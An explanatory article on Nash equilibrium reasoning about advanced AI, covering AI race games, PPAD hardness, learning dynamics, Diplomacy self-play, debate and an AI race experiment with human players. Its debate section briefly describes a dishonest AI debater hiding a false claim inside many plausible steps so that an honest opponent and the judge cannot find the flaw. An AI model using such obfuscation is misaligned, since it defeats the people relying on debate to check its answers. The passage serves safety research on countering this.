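# The limits of Nash equilibrium reasoning about advanced AI

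## What a Nash equilibrium predicts and what it assumes

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player in a game, such that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The mathematician John Nash defined it in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). Economists, political scientists and biologists have since used it to analyse situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do.

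Writers on artificial intelligence use Nash equilibrium for several purposes. Some use it to forecast how companies and states will race to build more capable systems. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), for example, models two firms that share a risk of disaster. Others use it to design training. The method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacking and a defending language model towards the single equilibrium of a game between them. Others try to predict how AI agents will treat one another, as in *LLM Active Alignment* (2026).

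### Games, best responses and equilibria

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player, and it may represent money, market share, safety or survival. A best response is a strategy that has the highest payoff for a player, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, suggest an announcement test, in which strategies form an equilibrium if nobody would want to reconsider after all players announced their strategies at the same moment.

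Players may also use a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities, as an inspector might when deciding whether to audit, rather than a pure strategy, which means always taking the same action. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because whatever the two players show, at least one of them would have done better with something else. If both play each move with probability 1/3, neither can do better by switching strategies alone. Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

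Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Before Nash, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had largely confined their equilibrium concept to two-player zero-sum games. Nash pointed out that all equilibria of such a game give a player the same expected payoff, so it makes little difference which one the players reach. In all other games, called general-sum, a player's payoff can differ greatly between equilibria. Competition between AI developers is general-sum if there is an outcome, such as a serious accident, that both would give something up to avoid.

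### An example with two AI developers

Suppose two companies, A and B, are developing AI. Each can either restrain itself, going slowly enough to test its systems properly, or race. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Restraint by both companies is an equilibrium, since a company that switched to racing would lower its payoff from 4 to 3. Racing by both is also an equilibrium, since a company that switched to restraint would lower its payoff from 2 to 0.

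The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each company restrains with probability 2/3. If the rival restrains with probability *p*, restraint pays 4*p* on average and racing pays 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* = 2/3, so neither company can do better by changing its strategy, and each expects a payoff of 8/3, or about 2.67. By the same calculation, a company that is unsure of its rival should restrain if it puts the chance of the rival's restraint above 2/3, and race if it puts the chance lower.

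This game has multiple equilibria, and the theory does not determine which one the players will reach. A forecaster therefore cannot use it alone to predict whether the companies will race. Theorists have proposed extra criteria for choosing among equilibria, and *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, mentions payoff dominance and risk dominance among them. The two criteria select different equilibria in this game. Payoff dominance selects mutual restraint, which is better for everyone. Risk dominance, in a symmetric game with two actions, selects the action with the higher average payoff against a rival who is equally likely to take either. Here that action is racing, which earns an average of 2.5, compared with 2 for restraint.

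If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing is better against both a restrained rival (5 rather than 4) and a racing one (2 rather than 0). This eliminates the mutual-restraint and mixed equilibria, leaving only mutual racing, although both companies would prefer 4 each to 2 each. This game is the prisoner's dilemma. According to Holt and Roth, Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood first ran it as an experiment at the Rand Corporation in January 1950, to show that Nash's equilibrium would not necessarily predict behaviour well. Nash's thesis adviser, Albert Tucker, then added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor gives reasons to confess. In the first experiment and many later ones, players often achieved at least some cooperation.

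Between the two games, as the lone racer's payoff *x* rises, a company must be more confident that its rival will show restraint before restraint is worthwhile. It must believe the chance of this is above 2/(6 − *x*), which is 2/3 when *x* is 3 and 0.8 when *x* is 3.5. The threshold reaches 1 when *x* is 4, and for any higher payoff restraint isn't worthwhile even if the company is certain of its rival's restraint.

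The prediction depends on payoffs that the analyst chose. The second game differs from the first in only one number, and its companies are no more aggressive or short-sighted. Nobody can observe that number directly, because it combines the value of a lead with the likelihood and severity of an accident. Writers on rivalry between states disagree about these payoffs. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), states value relative capability over absolute safety, which produces a prisoner's dilemma. *Game Theory*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, also explains AI races this way. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance. They judge the dangers of war, loss of control and concentrated power to be so great that each state would rather hold back if the other did. Their game, which they call a trust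 dilemma, has two pure equilibria, like the first game above.

### Reaching an equilibrium by reasoning

The definition describes a stable outcome but not how players reach it. They might reach it by reasoning. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) examines what they would have to know about each other for this to work.

A player is rational, in the sense used here, if it maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs. If every player is rational and knows both its own payoffs and what the others will do, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium, more or less by definition. The demanding assumption is that each player knows what the others will do.

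Their main results therefore concern beliefs. A player's conjecture is the set of probabilities it assigns to the other players' actions. A fact is mutual knowledge if every player knows it, and common knowledge if every player also knows that every player knows it, and so on without end. If two players have mutual knowledge of the payoffs, of each other's rationality and of their conjectures, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose player A thinks player B might choose a certain action. Because A knows B's payoffs, B's conjecture about A, and that B is rational, that action must be a best response to B's conjecture. The same argument applies to the actions B thinks A might choose.

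With three or more players, two of them may hold different views of a third, so the conditions are stricter. The players still need only mutual knowledge of payoffs and rationality, but they now need common knowledge of their conjectures. They also need a common prior, which means that any differences between their probabilities come from differences in their information.

One of the paper's examples shows that, without a common prior, players can all be rational and their beliefs can be common knowledge without those beliefs forming an equilibrium. Two players each show heads or tails, one hoping for a match and the other for a mismatch. A third player can take a guaranteed 2 or bet on a match, which pays 3 if the two match and nothing otherwise. If the two choices are independent and each is fifty-fifty, the bet is worth 1.5 and the third player should refuse it. But the third player believes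 the two will match with probability 3/4, which makes the bet look worth 2.25, so the third player bets.

Aumann and Brandenburger stress that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because players can reach an equilibrium by accident. They also show that the result no longer holds if any of the conditions is removed or even made much weaker.

The example of the two developers shows how players can fail to reach an equilibrium when they don't know each other's conjectures. Suppose that A restrains because it expects B to restrain, while B races because it expects A to race. Both are rational and know all the payoffs, but A ends up with 0 and B with 3, which is not an equilibrium. If A had known what B expected, it would have foreseen B's move. In the prisoner's dilemma such a mistake is harmless, since racing is best whatever the rival does and a company needs to know only its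 own payoffs. Players need to know the most where there are multiple equilibria. Even when they have that knowledge, the equilibrium is in their beliefs and not necessarily in their actions. Two companies that each give the other a 2/3 chance of restraint have no reason to prefer either action, so one may still race while the other restrains.

Players may not be able to know each other's beliefs. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has about customers, as a case where they can, though they add that they do not want to make too much of it. Companies racing towards a new technology have no such record of earlier races. When people play a game only once, Holt and Roth expect them to rely on introspection about what the others might think, which they consider likely to be quite imprecise.

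### Reaching an equilibrium by learning or copying

Players who cannot reason this far may still reach an equilibrium by trial and error. Nash proposed this interpretation in a passage of his thesis that *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* quotes. He imagined a population of participants for each position in the game. They need not understand the game's full structure, but they gather evidence about which strategies do better. Evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread when players copy successful ones, develops the same idea.

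Suppose developers in a large population meet in pairs and play the first version of the game. If more than 2/3 of them restrain, restraint has a higher payoff than racing and spreads until everyone restrains. If fewer than 2/3 do, racing spreads until everyone races. The initial share that restrains therefore determines which of the two pure equilibria the population reaches. The mixed equilibrium also satisfies the definition of a Nash equilibrium, but even the smallest disturbance moves the population away from it.

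Players can reach an equilibrium through copying or simple trial and error without much intelligence, but only if they face the same situation many times, the payoffs stay stable enough for past lessons to apply, and they can survive their mistakes. If a developer could learn that racing was a mistake only through a catastrophe, it might not get another chance to choose differently.

More sophisticated players form beliefs about their rivals and revise them as play goes on. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, traces the theory of such learning to Kalai and Lehrer, who showed in 1993 that these players approach a Nash equilibrium if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth". This roughly means that the beliefs do not rule out what the rivals will actually do. Nachbar later proved that this condition can conflict with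 requiring players to respond perfectly in every possible situation. Kang requires accurate forecasts and good responses only along the course that play actually takes. Under this weaker requirement, he proves that AI agents which update their beliefs and act on samples from them eventually come close to an equilibrium. The proof covers infinitely repeated games, except for a class in which learning and best response cannot coexist.

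No such result covers every game. In some variants of rock-paper-scissors, a population that copies successful strategies cycles forever. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players who adjust their strategies without regard to each other's payoffs are not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, even when the game has only one. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) concluded that Nash equilibria are "fundamentally incomplete as predictors of long-term player behavior". The amount of computation needed to find an equilibrium also matters, mainly for AI systems that learn by playing each other. In Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Noam Nisan argues that anyone who expects the players of a particular game to find an equilibrium easily has to explain why they would.

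### Forecast, stability test and training target

Much of this counts against using an equilibrium to forecast what the players will do. But an analyst can also use an equilibrium to test whether an agreement is stable, and an engineer can use it as a target for training. An objection to one of these uses may not apply to the others.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports on language-model agents that allocated network resources in one game and acted as competing producers in another. When the prompts covered several rounds and the context was non-zero-sum, the agents tended to cooperate and did not converge to Nash equilibria. The results depend on the prompts and the models, but they are limited evidence against using Nash equilibrium to predict how such agents will behave. They do not show that the cooperation would continue if an agent looked for a profitable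 deviation, and they do not address whether an equilibrium is a sensible training target.

An agreement passes the stability test if no party would gain by breaking it alone. An agreement to restrain passes in the first version of the developers' game and fails in the second. Holt and Roth regard the test as useful even where the equilibrium predicts badly, because cooperation that is not an equilibrium tends to be hard to maintain. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a halt to superintelligence research in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* They say their method identifies stable outcomes but does not predict what a rival state will do.

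Passing the test may still not be enough. Robert Aumann's argument in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) applies directly to the developers. A company wants its rival to show restraint even if it plans to race, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. It would therefore promise restraint whatever it planned to do, so the promise carries no information. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, notes that Farrell and Rabin suspected talk would still bring players to the better outcome. The experiments in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* support Aumann, since agreements to play an equilibrium were fragile when players had a strict preference about what their opponent did. In the developers' game, something other than the promise has to make each side more than 2/3 confident that the other will show restraint. Katzke and Futerman suggest verification, and point out that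 it need not be perfect because neither side has to be certain.

When an equilibrium is used as a training target, it does not matter whether companies or people ever play equilibria, because the engineer writes the game, sets the payoffs and trains the systems in it. But training may not reach the equilibrium, and the equilibrium may not be the behaviour the engineer wanted. The second problem is easy to overlook. For example, debate is a training method in which two AI systems argue before a judge. In earlier models of learning in debate, the debaters' average play converged to an equilibrium. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the correctness of the equilibrium answer was only an assumption in those models.

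## AI systems trained by playing against each other

Self-play, in which an AI system trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker. These games are zero-sum, and most of the successes came in two-player games. In general-sum games or games with more than two players, training may fail to reach a Nash equilibrium because the equilibrium is too hard to compute or because the learning process moves away from it.

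### The 2006 hardness theorem

In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009), Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou give the full proof of a theorem they announced in 2006, that finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete, but much of the difficulty of NP-complete problems seems to come from the possibility that no solution exists. A Nash equilibrium always exists, so the theorem instead uses PPAD, a class of problems that always have solutions.

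The model problem for PPAD is End of the Line. It concerns a directed graph, a collection of points joined by arrows, in which each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Such a graph consists of separate paths and loops. The solver knows one point where a path starts and has to find any other point where a path starts or ends. Another such point must exist because the graph is finite and the path from the known start cannot run back into itself. The graph is too large to write down, so the solver has only a short program that computes the neighbours of any point. If each point has a label of 300 binary digits, there can be about 10⁹⁰ points. Following the path always works eventually, but nobody knows a fast general method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

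The proof has two directions. One turns the search for an equilibrium into a path-following problem, starting from Nash's existence proof. That proof uses a rule that adjusts any combination of mixed strategies by shifting each player's probabilities towards actions that would give it a higher payoff. A combination that the rule leaves unchanged is an equilibrium, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists. To find it approximately in two dimensions, the method divides the space of strategies into tiny triangles and gives each corner one of three colours according to the direction in which the rule moves it. If a triangle has all three colours, its corners move in conflicting directions although they are very close together, so they can hardly be moving at all. The search for such a triangle enters from the boundary through a side with one red and one yellow corner, and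 keeps crossing red-yellow sides. No triangle has more than two of these sides, so the path never branches, and it can end only at a triangle with all three colours.

The other direction turns any End of the Line problem into a game whose equilibria reveal the end of a path. The three computer scientists explain the method in a shorter article of the same title in *Communications of the ACM*. They first convert the graph into a continuous function on a cube, with fixed points only near the ends of paths. They then write the function as a circuit of arithmetic operations and replace each operation with a small game. Each player in these games chooses "stop" or "go", and its probability of choosing "go" represents a number.

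Multiplication, for example, takes four players. Players *x*, *y* and *z* go with probabilities *X*, *Y* and *Z*. Player *w* earns *XY* on average for stopping and *Z* for going, while *z* earns a reward for doing the opposite of *w*. If *Z* were greater than *XY*, *w* would go, so *z* would stop and *Z* would be 0, which cannot be greater than *XY*. If *Z* were less than *XY*, *w* would stop, so *z* would go and *Z* would be 1, which cannot be less than *XY*. In equilibrium, therefore, *Z* equals *XY*. Such games are linked to compute the whole function, and further payoffs make the players that represent the input match those that represent the output. The combined game is in equilibrium only at a fixed point of the function, or close to one, because the comparison step introduces a small error.

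The resulting game has many players. An early version of the proof reduced them to four, each acting for a group of the original players, and a later version to three. Each of the three also plays a high-stakes variant of rock-paper-scissors, which stops it from favouring the most lucrative members of its group. A few months later, Chen and Deng noticed that the construction needs multiplication only by constants, which two players can simulate, so the two-player problem is just as hard. Earlier papers in the series had conjectured that it would be easy.

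### Games and equilibria that are easier to compute

The theorem concerns the worst case. If no fast method solves every problem in PPAD, then no fast method finds an equilibrium in every game, but a particular game may still be easy. Nobody has proved that no such method exists. One would exist if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, and one might exist even if P and NP differ.

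Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, showed that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game stays hard after small random changes to the payoffs, under a slightly stronger assumption about PPAD. The hard games are therefore not just isolated cases. They add that this does not necessarily make games hard to solve in practice. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, from 1964, takes exponential time on some two-player games, but Daskalakis and colleagues describe it as apparently efficient in practice.

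Computers can solve a two-player zero-sum game efficiently if its payoffs are available as a table. They find the probabilities of choosing each action that guarantee a player the highest average payoff, whatever its opponent does. This is a linear program, the task of maximising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, but its table would need a row for every complete plan of play, so chess programs cannot use this method directly.

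Correlated equilibria are also tractable. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator randomly draws a combination of actions and privately tells each player its own part, and no player gains by disobeying. In the first version of the developers' game, a mediator could toss a coin to decide whether to tell both companies to restrain or both to race. A company told to restrain knows its rival has the same instruction, so it gets 4 by obeying and 3 by racing. A company told to race gets 2 by obeying and 0 by restraining. The equilibrium conditions are linear in the probabilities of the combinations, so a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium from the payoff table. In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently, so the conditions involve products of their probabilities.

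### Approximate equilibria and the AI proofs of 2026

Players may be content with an approximate equilibrium, in which none can gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Chen, Deng and Teng proved in *Computing Nash Equilibria* that the problem is still as hard as any in PPAD if ε must shrink as the game grows, even if it shrinks only in proportion to a small power of the number of actions. For a fixed ε, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta found a faster method for two players. There is always an approximate equilibrium in which each player chooses evenly from a short list of actions, possibly with repeats, so a computer can try all the lists. This takes time of about *n* to the power (log *n*)/ε² for *n* actions, which is more than polynomial but less than exponential. The method is still impractical for large games, because with 1,000 actions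 and an ε of 0.1, the lists have at least several hundred entries.

Chen, Deng and Teng conjectured that a polynomial-time algorithm would be found for fixed ε. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, gave strong evidence against this. He proved that for some fixed ε the existing algorithm is close to the fastest possible, provided that End of the Line takes nearly exponential time, an assumption he called the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) for PPAD. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lectures, treats it as far from clear whether such an assumption is true.

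The original Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved this with an AI-generated proof, and Anthropic published its own proof soon afterwards. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the bound that OpenAI's algorithm achieves. For *n* variables, the exponent is roughly *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*).

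This does not overturn Rubinstein's result. The algorithm applies to End of the Line, because a program of a given size translates into a formula with a proportional number of variables. But it reduces the exponent by less than a logarithmic factor, and Rubinstein's hypothesis allows for logarithmic factors there. A stricter hypothesis without that allowance would now be false. The refutation also weakens one of the reasons he gave for his version, the wide use of ETH. It does not affect his other reason, a set of matching lower bounds for methods that treat the program as a black box.

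The 2006 theorem needs only the weaker assumption that PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm, and a smaller exponent does not affect that assumption. *Open No More* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, describes 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a faster matrix multiplication algorithm. The post highlights no fast algorithm for PPAD, and its author, Lance Fortnow, judges that none of the results brings the P versus NP question closer to an answer.

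### If computers cannot find it, can markets or AI systems?

Daskalakis and colleagues concluded from their theorem that "if your laptop can't find [an equilibrium], then, probably, neither can the market." If the players of every game quickly reached an equilibrium by ordinary calculation, a computer could find it quickly by simulating them. The same reasoning applies to AI agents, which are already computer programs.

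The argument works against the claim that players will find an equilibrium in whatever game they face, but much less against a forecast about one particular game. Anyone can solve the developers' game by hand, and most models of AI races are about as small. Those models are unreliable because of uncertainty about the payoffs and about which equilibrium the players will expect. The argument applies better to large interactions without much structure, such as a market in which thousands of AI agents each have many possible strategies.

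Structure can also make equilibria easier to approximate in large games. In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends on how many others choose each action, not on who they are, as in traffic congestion and some markets. An article in *Communications of the ACM* reports an efficient method of approximating equilibria in these games. Rubinstein proved that, without such structure, the number of payoffs a method must look up to find even an approximate equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players. The proof does not rely on any unproved hypothesis.

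More computing power therefore helps solve a game of fixed size, but it only slowly increases the size of game that can be solved. A computer 1,000 times faster can follow a path 1,000 times longer in the same time, but adding ten binary digits to the labels can make the path 1,024 times longer. A better algorithm may not help in practice either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm for 3-SAT amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any input that could fit in a computer's memory.

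Two AI systems might choose different equilibria even if they had unlimited power to find them. They could agree in advance to play the one with the highest total payoff, but finding it is an NP-complete problem.

### Learning that does not settle

AI systems in self-play usually adjust their strategies in response to results rather than computing an equilibrium directly. The rule they follow to make these adjustments is called their learning dynamics. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player A wins 1 from player B if the coins match and loses 1 to player B if they differ. The only equilibrium is for each player to choose heads with probability 1/2.

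Let *a* be A's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and *b* the same for B. A's average payoff is *ab* and B's is −*ab*, so the equilibrium is at *a* = *b* = 0. If B favours heads, A gains by moving towards heads, but once A favours heads, B gains by moving towards tails. When both adjust continuously, at a rate proportional to the possible gain, the pair (*a*, *b*) circles the equilibrium forever. When they adjust in steps, say by adding 0.1*b* to *a* and subtracting 0.1*a* from *b*, the squared distance from equilibrium grows by 1% at each step, so the distance doubles after about 140 steps.

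Each learner correctly improves against what its opponent is doing now, but the opponent is changing too, so each faces a non-stationary environment. Better results for one system against the current version of the other therefore do not show that the pair is getting closer to equilibrium.

Changing the learning rule can solve the problem in some games, and researchers have proposed dozens of rules. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) report in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the known guarantees mostly cover special classes, such as two-player zero-sum games and games in which one player has only two actions. Even the rule Nash used in his 1950 existence proof can cycle.

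Many AI systems learn only from their own rewards, which partly explains why training them against each other may not lead to a Nash equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no deterministic learning rule that responds only to current play and ignores other players' payoffs is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game. The theorem does not cover rules that use memory or random experimentation.

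In 2023 Milionis and colleagues constructed a two-player game with three actions per player and proved that no learning dynamics converge to exactly its set of Nash equilibria, regardless of what the players know. Biggar and colleagues point out two limits of this result. The game is degenerate, meaning its payoffs contain numerical coincidences that almost all games lack, and the proof uses a demanding definition of convergence.

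Biggar and colleagues show that nondegenerate games always have dynamics that converge to equilibrium. In the simplest kind, the players move straight towards one chosen equilibrium from wherever they are, but the direction is hard to compute. Any single step determines a line that contains an equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues give a fast method for finding the equilibria on a given line. If players could compute the step quickly, they could therefore find an equilibrium quickly, and every problem in PPAD could be solved quickly after all. If they could quickly compute the steps of a second, more complicated kind, they could also quickly determine whether a game has more than one equilibrium, which is an NP-hard problem.

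The same obstacle has been conjectured to apply to every rule that always converges, meaning that if players could compute each step quickly, every problem in PPAD could be solved quickly. The 2006 theorem does not settle this, because a rule might have easy steps but need exponentially many of them. The usual style of proof, which treats the rule as a black box, has also been shown to be unlikely to establish the conjecture. It is still unknown whether any rule converges in all games and has steps that are easy to compute.

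Defenders of learning can reply that players need not reach a Nash equilibrium to behave predictably. A player's regret is how much better it would have done by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. No-regret learning rules drive average regret to zero whatever the opponents do, and they take little computation in games of moderate size. If all players use them, the record of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, a mediator tells each player what to do, and no player would gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing its instruction. If the rules also drive a stricter form of regret to zero, the record of joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

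In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies then approach a Nash equilibrium, even if their current strategies keep cycling. An engineer can therefore deploy the average strategy instead of the final one. In general-sum games, the guarantee is weaker and covers only correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but there are usually many more correlated equilibria, so a forecaster who predicts one of them is predicting an outcome that is easier to reach but less specific.

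### Self-play in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is a test of self-play beyond two-player zero-sum games. Seven players compete for territory in Europe before the First World War. They write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time, and a player usually needs support from others to advance. In the no-press version, the players cannot talk. A turn can have more than 10²⁰ possible actions.

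*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin et al., 2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human games. DORA reached superhuman performance in a two-player variant of Diplomacy, but in the seven-player game its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had started from human data. A convention about whom to support or when to trust a neighbour can work well among players who share it but fail with others.

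Bakhtin and colleagues took this as the first strong evidence of multiple equilibria in Diplomacy, and concluded that self-play alone might not be enough for superhuman play. The evidence is indirect, because nobody can check whether either kind of agent had reached an equilibrium in such a large game. Some of the mismatch could exist because training ended before they reached one. In either case, the agent's success against copies of itself poorly predicted how it would do with different players.

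The successor, Diplodocus, used human games to deal with this. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin and colleagues first trained a model to imitate human players, then trained agents by self-play to maximise their reward minus a penalty for departing from the imitation model. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games. They ranked first and third on an Elo rating, which estimates skill from results.

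The penalty supplied information that is not in the rules of Diplomacy, namely which conventions people follow. Developers could use the penalty because they had a large record of human games. AI agents entering a new kind of market or negotiation may have no comparable record to learn from.

### Debate

Training by debate faces both the computational problem and the learning problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) showed that, under idealised assumptions, optimal debaters could lead a judge with limited computing power to correct answers on very hard questions. This guarantee applies at equilibrium and does not show that training gets there. A dishonest debater might, for instance, break a false claim into so many plausible steps that an honest opponent could not find the flaw with any realistic amount of computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator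 Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a remedy. One system, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them without having to locate a particular flaw. The paper proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the conclusion is stable, which roughly means that it does not depend on very small errors in those probabilities. Even in such cases, developers would still need evidence that training produces honest play.

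## An AI race game played by people and by language models

AI race models are usually theoretical, but in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race game for money. The game's equilibria take only a little arithmetic to find, so the players' choices are a direct test of the equilibrium predictions.

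### The rules

Two players each act as a company and simultaneously choose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moves the company forward one step and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. Players also earn points each round. Each player gets 1 point if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player gets 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so races last nine rounds on average.

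The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 points. If the companies tie, each gets 50. A company that wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The loser keeps its round payoffs and faces no setback, however often it chose Unsafe. Within any single round, choosing Unsafe earns a company more whatever its rival does, so the risk of a setback is the only reason to choose Safe.

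### Equilibria with two strategies and with four

Suppose a company must be either always safe or always unsafe, and let *p* be the maximum risk. The table gives the average payoff of the company in the left-hand column.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 121.6(1 − *p*) | 68(1 − *p*) |

Two safe companies each get half the prize (50 points) plus 1 point a round for nine rounds, for a total of 59. Two unsafe companies each get 50 + 18 = 68, but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. A lone unsafe company gets the whole prize plus 2.4 points a round, subject to the same risk, and its safe rival gets 0.6 points a round.

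Mutual safety is an equilibrium if 59 is at least 121.6(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be at least 0.515. Mutual unsafety is an equilibrium if 68(1 − *p*) is at least 5.4, which requires *p* to be at most 0.921. When the maximum risk is 10%, only mutual unsafety is an equilibrium, while at 60% and 90% both outcomes are. At 90%, each company gets 6.8 in the unsafe equilibrium, but a company that switched to safety alone would get 5.4.

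Fernández Domingos and Han then add two strategies that copy the rival's previous move. Conditionally Safe opens with Safe, and Conditionally Antisocial Safe opens with Unsafe. With these added, Always Safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Conditionally Antisocial Safe gets half a step ahead of an always-safe rival in the first round, then plays Safe and stays ahead. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, its chance of a setback is 10%, and its expected score is about 99 points instead of 59.

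Mutual unsafety also stops being an equilibrium at 90%. Against an always-unsafe rival, a Conditionally Safe company loses half a step in the first round and matches the rival from then on. It finishes just behind, so it never faces a setback, and it averages 16.6 points instead of the 6.8 it would average by also playing Unsafe. At 60%, mutual unsafety averages 27.2 points, so a company does worse by deliberately finishing behind. The only pure equilibria at 10% and 60% therefore have both companies playing Unsafe throughout, while the only one at 90% has both playing Conditionally Safe.

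Both analyses use the same rules and payoffs, but their predictions for 60% and 90% differ because one includes two more strategies. Adding more strategies can change the predictions again. Against a Conditionally Safe rival at 90%, a company could play Safe for four rounds, Unsafe in the fifth and Safe from then on. One race in five ends at that point, and the company takes the whole prize with an 18% risk of a setback. In the other races, the rival answers with one Unsafe move and the two finish level. The plan averages about 61 points, slightly more than the 59 from staying safe, so mutual Conditional Safety would not be an equilibrium if players could use this plan.

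### What the participants did

The analysis covers 338 people recruited online, who played for a prize worth £2.

| Maximum risk | Equilibrium with two strategies | Equilibrium with four strategies | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Unsafe | Unsafe | 64% |
| 60% | Safe or Unsafe | Unsafe | 56% |
| 90% | Safe or Unsafe | Safe | 56% |

The four-strategy analysis predicts a complete reversal between 60% and 90%, but the participants behaved almost identically at those two levels.

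Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected more Safe choices at 90% than at 60%. They also expected people's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis.

The researchers added the 10% version later, after participants' behaviour had not matched their original model. Unsafe choices were significantly more common in that version, but its mix of participants was also different. About 69% were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. The difference in unsafe choices was not significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

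The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing that the planned ones had failed. The clearest finding is that people responded to their rival's last move. Their odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This association appeared in every version of the regression that included the rival's last move, but the researchers caution that it does not isolate the causal effect of that move, because each move depends on the whole history of the race.

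The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. In the simplest regression that includes race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. When the regression lets the effect of position vary with the previous moves, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but only if both players had just chosen Safe. This effect is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it loses significance if the regression leaves out each player's first move.

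The experiment also leaves out harm to others, a central feature of many AI race models. In the game, a setback hurts only the company that took the risk, whereas a serious AI accident could also harm its rival and the public.

### An evolutionary model of the race

Fernández Domingos and Han also tried to explain the results with evolutionary game theory, which replaces reasoning with imitation. In their model, each member of a population uses one of the four strategies. Occasionally a member compares its average payoff with another's and may copy the other's strategy. If the other earns *d* points more, the probability of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where β is the strength of selection. When β is 2, a member copies a strategy that earns one point more 88% of the time. When β is 0, it copies 50% of the time, whatever the payoffs. Members also occasionally switch to a random strategy (mutation).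 The model's prediction is the long-run average share of Unsafe choices.

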